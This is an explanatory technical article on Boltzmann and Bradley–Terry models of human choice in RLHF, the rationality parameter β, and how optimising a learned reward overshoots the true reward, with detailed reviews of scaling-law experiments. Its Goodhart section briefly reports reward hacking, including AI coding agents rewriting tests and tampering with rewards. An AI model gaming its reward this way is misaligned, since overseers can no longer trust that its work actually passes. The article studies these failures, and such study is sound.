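# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice and the over-optimisation of learned rewards

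## From human choices to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. It suits tasks such as writing a helpful reply or a fair summary, where most people can recognise good work but nobody can write down a rule for it. Developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They fit a score to the answers, then adjust the system until its outputs score highly. In their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) credit the approach with a central role in systems such as InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions.

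Fitting a score to choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. Real mistakes may follow a pattern, which then ends up in the score. This does little harm when the score is only used to describe existing outputs. It matters more once a system searches for the highest-scoring outputs, because the search also favours outputs that the score overrates. Past some point, a higher score can mean a worse result. Whether the Boltzmann assumption is good enough to prevent this depends on every step between the first human choice and the finished system.

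### Fitting a reward to choices

Suppose a language model has written two summaries of a newspaper article about a town that is closing its bridge for repairs. Summary A has two sentences and gets the dates right. Summary B fills a paragraph, reads smoothly and adds detail about traffic. A person looks at both and picks one. The developer records only this choice, without a score or a reason.

The true reward is what the person values in a summary, and nobody can measure it directly. A developer can instead build a reward model, a neural network that takes in the article and a summary and returns a single number, the learned reward. Developers often make one by replacing the output layer of a trained language model with a layer that produces one number, as Liu and colleagues describe.

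The Boltzmann assumption connects that number with choices. For two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on A's reward minus B's. The developer collects people's choices between summaries of many articles and adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible (a maximum-likelihood fit). Length will raise the score if people mostly chose the longer summary, and so will accuracy if they mostly chose the accurate one and the network can detect accuracy. Adding 10 points to the score of every summary of the bridge article would not change any predicted choice, so the developer can use the choices to estimate how much better one summary is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

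### Optimising against the learned reward

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Here, the policy is the language model that writes the summaries. Developers can use the reward model to train the policy or to filter its outputs.

In each round of training, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the summaries that scored well. The algorithm usually maximises the average learned reward minus a penalty, τ × KL, where KL is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting policy, and τ sets the penalty's weight.

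KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy, and is zero if the two are the same. For each output sampled from the trained policy, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. If the starting policy writes summaries A and B equally often, and the trained policy writes B nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

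Developers add the penalty because the reward model's scores are learned from choices between fairly ordinary summaries, so they become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from those. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the exact solution to the penalised problem, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(learned reward/τ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The solution therefore exponentiates any error in the reward. Overrating one summary by half a point multiplies its odds relative to any other by about 2.7 when τ is 0.5, and by about 148 when τ is 0.1.

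Filtering leaves the policy alone. In best-of-n, the policy draws n summaries of the bridge article and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger n means harder optimisation, and a short calculation gives the distance travelled. Rank all possible outputs by learned reward, and let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

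KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. For example, if a policy has only two possible outputs, equally likely, then best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. That gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to draw the same output twice, which is usually true of paragraph-length text at moderate n. KL is a reasonable gauge of how hard one method has optimised, but it is a poor way to compare two methods. Gao and colleagues found that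 reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable improvement.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the human choices. DPO still relies on the same assumption about choice because, as Liu and colleagues show, it amounts to fitting the same Bradley–Terry model with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

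Human picks are also no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and coding, developers can train on checkable rewards, where a program tests whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues think these complement learned preferences but do not replace them, because a checker measures a narrow kind of quality that excludes helpfulness, tone and style. Nathan Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes post-training (the training that follows a language model's first pass over large amounts of text) as a mixture of the two, and adds that learning from preferences also improves mathematical reasoning and coding. Neither work is a developer's report on its own training run, so it is uncertain how much human preferences contribute to any particular system. Checkable rewards can also be imperfect. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the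 Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that tests only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The danger in optimising an imperfect score is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1990s writing about audit and accountability. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures now grouped under the name into four types, and concede that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

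Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus random error, the summary with the top score is probably good, but its score probably also overstates how good it is. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a summary that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in true reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type unavoidable for any inexact measure. Gao and colleagues note that under these conditions the expected true reward keeps rising with the learned reward, only more slowly. Noise of this kind therefore cannot by itself explain why a policy gets worse.

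Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the range that the human raters saw, so the reward model scores length highly, and the optimised policy then writes answers far longer than any in that range. Gao and colleagues report having seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

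Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Summary length can also illustrate this mechanism. Including more information tends to make a summary longer, but padding also makes it longer without adding information. In this case, length itself never contributed to quality, even within the range that the raters saw.

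Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with rewards as one class of exploit, typical of AI agents that write code or use tools.

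Over-optimisation begins when these effects do net harm, so that further optimisation raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward. If the true reward stayed flat, further optimisation would only waste effort. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make the same distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which extra optimisation is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur.

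Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with ordinary overfitting. A reward model overfits when it matches the picks in its training data but predicts fresh picks of the same kind badly. The developer can catch this by holding some picks back as a test. In over-optimisation, as Lambert describes it, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is not quite the right target. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is the score on a finite sample. On either view, testing on held-back picks can miss over-optimisation, because those picks concern the same sort of summaries as the training picks. A reward model can predict them well and still wrongly score the unusual summaries that only an optimised policy writes. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-back picks does not guarantee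 a good policy.

### Three gaps between the learned and the true reward

The learned reward can part from the true reward at three places in the process. Two intermediate rewards help to locate them. One is the approval reward, meaning whatever the person is trying to pick the higher amount of when comparing summaries. The other is the best-fit reward, the one that a Bradley–Terry fit would settle on if picks were unlimited. With all the rewards on a common scale, the total error is a sum:

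true − learned = (true − approval) + (approval − best-fit) + (best-fit − learned).

The last bracket is the data gap. A developer with a few thousand picks, hardly any of which involve very long summaries, has to rely on the network's extrapolation for those summaries. More picks shrink the gap, but only for the kinds of summary they cover. An optimised policy writes summaries that were rare or absent when people made their choices, so data that were ample for the starting policy can be sparse for the trained one.

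The middle bracket is the choice-model gap. It arises when the Boltzmann assumption misdescribes how people choose, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose tired raters tend to pick the longer of two summaries, though they would judge the shorter one better if they thought about it briefly. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors but not systematic ones, so fitting it to these choices assigns the longer summary too much reward. Collecting more choices from the same tired raters makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

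The first bracket is the target gap. A rater who has not read the bridge article cannot tell from the page that summary B's traffic figures are invented, and may sincerely prefer it. A perfect model of this rater's choices would recover exactly what the rater approves of, which is still not what the rater wants from a summary. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between labels and what people intend as a second source of over-optimisation. Their own experiments leave it out because a fixed reward model stands in for the human, and its labels are correct by definition.

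Different tests can reveal different errors in a reward model. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This divergence is evidence of errors specific to one half of the data. The test would miss an error common to both halves, such as a bias towards long answers, because both scores would rise together. Lambert considers it still an open research question which kinds of error cause the failures seen in practice.

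## The Boltzmann model and its noise parameter

Raters who compare the same two summaries do not all pick the same one, and a single rater may switch sides on a second reading. The Boltzmann model puts numbers on this inconsistency. When a person chooses from a set of options and each option c has a reward r(c), the chance of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The chance of each option is therefore proportional to exp(β × its reward). The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes almost all the probability.

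With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with β written out. If A is better by two points, a person with β = 0.5 picks A 73% of the time. The figure rises to 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2.

### Three derivations

Under a choice axiom named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only two options, they also choose A twice as often as B from a set of ten. If each option's weight is defined as its odds against a fixed reference option, the axiom implies that the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. Every positive weight is the exponential of some number, and writing that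 number as β r(c) gives the Boltzmann formula. The axiom guarantees that such numbers exist, but it is a further assumption that they measure what the person values.

A random-utility model starts from error instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a person who adds random noise to β r(c) for each option and picks the highest total. This gives the Boltzmann formula if the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The reason is easier to see using T = exp(−total), which is smallest for the option with the highest total. The chance that an option's T exceeds t is exp(−t × exp(β r(c))), which is also the chance of waiting longer than t for a random event that occurs at rate exp(β r(c)). Among several independent events of this kind, each comes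 first with a probability proportional to its rate, so the person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β r(c)).

Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve, with fewer errors at large gaps. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fitted versions of the Gumbel and normal models to 250,249 judgements about which of two photographed people was older. The Gumbel version ordered 79.20% of pairs correctly and the normal version 79.17%, so the exact shape of the noise hardly affected accuracy there.

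Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. They model a person whose average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall, and Jeon and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other pattern would build in something that the modeller does not know. Maximising entropy while holding the average reward and the total probability fixed leads to the condition

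log P(c) = β r(c) + constant,

which is the Boltzmann formula again. A larger shortfall goes with a smaller β. For two options that are two points apart, a person with β = 1 loses 0.24 points on average and a person with β = 0.5 loses 0.54.

This derivation justifies an assumption made with very little information, but it does not show how people actually choose. A modeller who also knew that tired raters favour long summaries would add that as a constraint, and the same principle would then produce a different formula.

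### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Jeon and colleagues wanted robots to learn from many kinds of human behaviour at once. They call a behaviour a reward-rational choice if the Boltzmann formula can describe it. To apply the formula, a modeller specifies the options the person chose from and a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. The rule is needed because the reward applies to the robot's behaviour, and a push or a spoken instruction has no reward of its own.

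In a comparison, the options are two routes that the robot might take, and they need no translation. In a demonstration, the person guides the robot along one route, and the options are all the routes they could have shown. Learning from demonstrations in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a correction, the person pushes a moving robot arm, and the options are all the pushes they might have given. The rule translates each push into a smoothly bent version of the planned route that passes through the arm's new position and keeps the original start and end. Switching the robot off can also be treated as a choice between the route that stops there and the route that the robot was about to complete.

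The same formula applies to each kind of feedback, with only the set of options in the denominator changing. A robot can therefore multiply the probabilities of several kinds of feedback, using a separate β for each, and look for the reward that makes all of the feedback likely.

The model's weak point is the set of options, which nobody observes except when the person is asked to compare given options. If a woman without a car takes the bus to work every day and the learner's set wrongly includes driving, the formula counts her bus rides as evidence that she dislikes driving. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

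### What the model implies about people

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator, so the log odds of choosing A over B are β × (r(A) − r(B)). The model's main implications follow from this.

In the Boltzmann model, errors become rarer as the reward gap grows. At β = 1, people pick the better option 73% of the time when it is better by one point, 88% for two points and 95% for three, so most mistakes should fall on close calls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Christiano and colleagues used a variant in 2017 that assumes a rater follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The error rate then never falls below 5%, however large the gap. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to such a rater's choices would shrink a true gap of 3 to about 2.3, and could never give an estimate above 2.9.

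The odds between two options also don't depend on what other options are available, as in Luce's axiom. This is implausible when some options are near-copies. If summaries A and B are equally good, the model gives each a one-half chance of being chosen. If a third summary is added that differs from B by only a comma, each gets a one-third chance. A person would probably still choose A about half the time, because any reason for preferring B to A also applies to its copy. This problem doesn't arise when raters compare only two summaries at a time, but the options available to someone giving a demonstration usually include many almost identical routes.

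Finally, under the model, the log odds of choosing A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 88% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some set of rewards can exactly reproduce people's choice probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This condition rules out more than circular preferences. Figures of 73%, 73% and 80% would violate it, even though each majority agrees with the order A, B, C. Whether people meet these conditions is an empirical question.

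### Learning from people's mistakes

Because the error rate depends on the reward gap, an analyst can use it to infer the size of the gap. An analyst who assumes β = 1 and sees people choose A over B 88% of the time can infer a gap of two points. If people chose perfectly, always picking A over B and B over C, their choices would show the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps. Jeon and colleagues show that in this case the formula reduces to a set of inequalities, each requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as the alternatives.

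An optimiser needs the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, because two policies can rank differently when the sizes change and the order doesn't. For example, one policy might always write summary B, while another writes A half the time and C the other half. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the first policy has the higher average reward, at 2 against 1.5. If the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, the second policy does, at 1.5 against 1.

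Large gaps are hard to measure, however, because people so rarely choose the worse option. Xing gives the information one choice carries about the gap as β² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better option. At β = 1, measuring a gap of 3 to a given precision takes about 5.5 times as many choices as measuring a gap near zero, and a gap of 5 takes about 38 times as many. When raters judge each pair only once, the reward model must also estimate error rates by pooling pairs that look similar. Its estimates of large gaps therefore rely heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

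Choices do not determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward while halving β changes no prediction. They do not determine the additive constant either. Shejole and colleagues fix both by centring the rewards on zero and scaling them to a standard size. Many developers set β to 1, which makes one point of reward equal to one unit of log odds.

The same ambiguity affects any judgement of how good the raters are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that the share of correct labels depends on β² times a variance that measures how widely the responses differ in reward. About 67.5% of labels are correct when that product is 1, and about 84% when it is 10. A low share may come from careless raters, or from careful raters comparing responses of nearly equal quality.

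### When β is wrong

Suppose every rater has β = 0.5 and the developer assumes β = 1. Given enough choices, the fit halves every reward and keeps their order. Xing confirms that a common multiplier only ever rescales the rewards, without reordering them. In KL-penalised training, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight τ, so the policy follows the same path but moves less far from its starting point. The developer can compensate by lowering τ, even without knowing the true β.

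A β that varies between comparisons can do more damage. Suppose A is two points better than B, and C is one point better than B. Raters who compare A with B at β = 0.5 prefer A 73% of the time, and raters who compare C with B at β = 2 prefer C 88% of the time. A fit that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of one point and two points, so it ranks C above A, even though A is one point better than C and the majority was right in both comparisons.

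Asking raters to compare A with C directly would not always help. Xing constructs a case with three options, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and has raters compare every pair. In one version, people choose the best option over the middle one 60% of the time and over the worst 60% of the time, but choose the middle option over the worst 88% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards matches all three percentages, and the closest fit ranks the middle option first because its 88% win rate against the worst option outweighs its 40% win rate against the best.

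Xing uses rational inattention to explain why β might vary. In this theory, people examine their options only as far as the effort seems worthwhile, and β is the inverse of the effort needed to gain information, so it falls when a difference is hard to detect. Raters may split evenly between two summaries because the summaries are equally good, or because one contains invented traffic figures that a rater would notice only by returning to the article. A Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in reward. If accuracy is hard to check and polish is obvious, the learned reward will give accuracy too little weight relative to polish, and a policy trained on it will tend to sacrifice accuracy.

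Sharpness also differs between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. People can therefore differ sixfold on the same visual task, but the experiment doesn't show that raters of text differ this much.

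Shejole and colleagues propose estimating a separate β for each person, which is feasible when people judge overlapping sets of items. On the photographs, this raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs, which left less for the method to correct. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial workers who clicked at random, favoured one side of the screen or deliberately gave wrong answers. As these grew to 44% of the workers, the plain Bradley–Terry fit deteriorated substantially, and the models with a β for each worker were the most robust.

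A separate β for each worker cannot help when every worker overlooks the same hidden flaw. Letting β vary freely between pairs does not help either. Xing proves that any rewards that agree with the majorities would then fit the choices perfectly, so the choices alone could not show which rewards are right. The developer needs other information, and response times are one candidate. In the experiment with the bars, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

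### Estimating β from a known reward

Developers can get outside information by watching people pursue a goal that the developers already know. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in a simulated grid of 100 coloured tiles. Each of four colours had its own reward, and the learner inferred these rewards from a simulated person's demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. The person first gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions, and the learner used it to estimate β. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

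Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that fixed β at 1 and one that was given the true β. They measured regret, which is zero if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and one if the behaviour is no better than random. When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the learner that estimated β had much lower regret than the one that fixed it at 1, and about the same regret as the one given the true value.

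Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks an option that is two points worse, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 12% at β = 1, but about 1 in 22,000 at an assumed β of 5, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after such a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their proof that a low guess is safe when the person never errs does not hold in general. It relies on the true reward remaining a maximum-likelihood answer at any β, but at any finite β, a reward that puts a wider gap between the chosen option and the rest fits an error-free choice better. The evidence for guessing low therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

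These results are consistent with the finding that a uniform error in β only rescales the rewards, because Ghosal and colleagues allowed only rewards of a fixed overall size in the grid. The learner therefore could not shrink its rewards to compensate for an excessive β. It also had very little data. A reward model with no fixed scale and many choices to learn from is less exposed to this error.

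The value of β also affects which questions are worth asking. A demonstration can offer more information than a comparison because the person selects one route out of many, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it does so only at high β. A very noisy demonstrator often picks a route that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the same person to two informative options. In a simulation where people were much better at comparisons than at demonstrations, a learner that chose its own questions did poorly if it assumed β = 1 for both. A low estimate of β is therefore safer for interpreting feedback than for deciding which feedback to request.

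### How far a learned β can absorb bias

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic errors. Some discounted later rewards too steeply, some attended mainly to the most intense moments of a route, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. The learner had no model of these biases and could adjust only β.

When the learner used demonstrations, estimating β reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on intense moments. For a person with both biases, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the estimated one. A learner that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. Estimating β made no difference for optimistic people. When the learner instead used decisions about when to stop the robot, estimating β reduced regret only slightly for short-sighted people. Even where estimating β helped, it often did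 much worse than a correct model of the bias.

A lower β helps because it makes the learner give less weight to biased feedback, but it does not identify the direction of the bias. In a case of extreme short-sightedness, Ghosal and colleagues found that the Boltzmann model reproduced the person's behaviour closely, but the learner still could not recover the reward because many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well. A good match to people's choices therefore does not guarantee the right reward, and proving formally which errors preserve the reward order requires more than a measure of fit.

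Seven people took part in a user study on the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations would be difficult. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. The estimate improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, and the method depends on telling people what to value, which Ghosal and colleagues concede may be difficult outside such a task. A developer can tell a participant that red tiles are worth more than blue ones, but cannot assign someone a complete set of values for judging essays in the same way.

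### Lowering β where bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid the need for a known reward by asking a language model how far to trust each choice. The model reads the prompt, both responses and the person's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

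for that comparison, where θ is a threshold and k sets how steeply β falls around it. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A pick with D = 0.2 therefore has a β of nearly 1, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of about 0.002. In practice the formula comes close to discarding every pick above the threshold.

The test used multiple-choice questions designed to provoke known biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues paired each correct answer with a biased one. They generated the labels without human raters, favouring the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters.

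On a dataset of about 29,000 questions, the model trained with a variable β answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The same model scored 42.4% before fine-tuning and 1.8% after training with β = 1. Other fixed values of β did no better, as expected, because when three in four labels favour the wrong answer, a uniform β can change the size of the learned gap but not its direction. On a second dataset, with only 21 test questions, the model trained with a variable β scored 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for the fixed values. It also scored 8 points higher than the model before fine-tuning, but that difference was not statistically significant.

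The improvement came from the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at β = 1. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by at most one point. In a separate trial on the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, ignoring which answer the person had picked, and the benefit disappeared.

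That last result suggests that the method filters out suspect evidence, using the judge's assessment of which answer is sound, rather than measuring noise. In the Boltzmann model, β describes how a person chooses between two options, so it must be the same whichever one they pick, but here it depends on the pick. If the correct answer is two points better, and β is 1 when the person chooses it and 0.002 when they choose the biased answer, the probabilities of the two choices are 88% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%. The method worked on questions with a correct answer that a language model could often recognise. Horter and colleagues did not test it on open-ended writing, where a judge might favour length or polish as the raters do and leave the biased choices at full weight.

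## Over-optimisation when the choice model is correct

Suppose every rater follows the Boltzmann formula exactly and approves of exactly what they value. The target gap and the choice-model gap then close, but the data gap remains because the reward model has learned from a limited number of choices between a limited range of outputs. If a wrong model of human choice were the only cause of over-optimisation, no amount of optimisation against this reward model would produce it. Researchers can test this with simulated raters programmed to follow the Boltzmann formula.

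### A simulated rater without errors

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, with language models much smaller than current ones. They needed to measure the true reward at many stages of optimisation, which would have cost too much with people, so they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter network, the gold reward model, in place of the human and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing, fitted reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest, and optimised a policy against each one.

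The simulated human always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better. Even with these error-free labels, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the learned reward kept rising. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

A simple curve fits each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. Then

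best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets the loss that builds up later.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak came at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, the gain would fall to zero at about 14.5 nats, which would take about five million draws. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × exp(a/b − 1), and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues note that this curve probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well when they tested it up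 to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same at every size while the coefficient b fell smoothly, so the peak came later and higher. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons did not help, because extra training could not supply the information the small datasets lacked, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

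The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. The decline in gold score is therefore an average over many questions, and a single question can depart from it. The pothole's score also illustrates that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

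Error-free labels are an extreme case of the Boltzmann model, in which β is infinite. The Bradley–Terry fit assumes a finite β, so it does not match these labels exactly. The labels order every pair correctly, but they are more consistent than the choices of a rater with finite β would be. Gao and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards after the experiments, which did not change the rewards' order. The mismatch might still have contributed to the decline, which is a reason to look at labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

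### How much gain the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied both kinds of label. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point.

In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The starting policy chooses among these without any information about reward, and the trained policy can use the labels. The average gain then satisfies

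gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Raising its average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, and shifting the whole distribution up by Δ achieves this minimum. If the KL divergence is limited to K nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most σ√(2K), however good the reward model is.

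The limit from M follows from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Rewards are independent in this model, so the labels provide no information about any other response, and choosing one of the others gives the mean reward on average. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing well among the responses in the data. The best of m independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, and setting m to about 2pM gives the limit.

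This counting argument would hold even if the data gave the exact reward of every response compared, so the same ceiling applies to error-free labels and to Bradley–Terry labels. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets allow gains of the same order with both kinds of label. Their method is to select about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once and score each response by its share of wins. With Bradley–Terry labels, the random errors largely cancel out across a response's many comparisons.

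Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons cap the average gain at 4.2 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises the cap only to 4.3. The useful KL budget also grows slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. A policy that draws n responses can find kinds that occur about once in n, while a dataset of M comparisons contains kinds that occur about once in 2M. When n is much larger than 2M, the policy can select responses too rare to have appeared in the data.

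To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and formed 300 pairs of responses to each, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached.

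For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peak gain clearly grows much more slowly than the dataset. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for √log M was stronger for the larger reward models.

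Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two smaller reward models with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula at β = 1, so the choice model was exactly right. Of these labels, 33.6% disagreed with the gold ranking. They found the same slow growth, and √log M explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, though log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest model. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, computed on the same pool of responses. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

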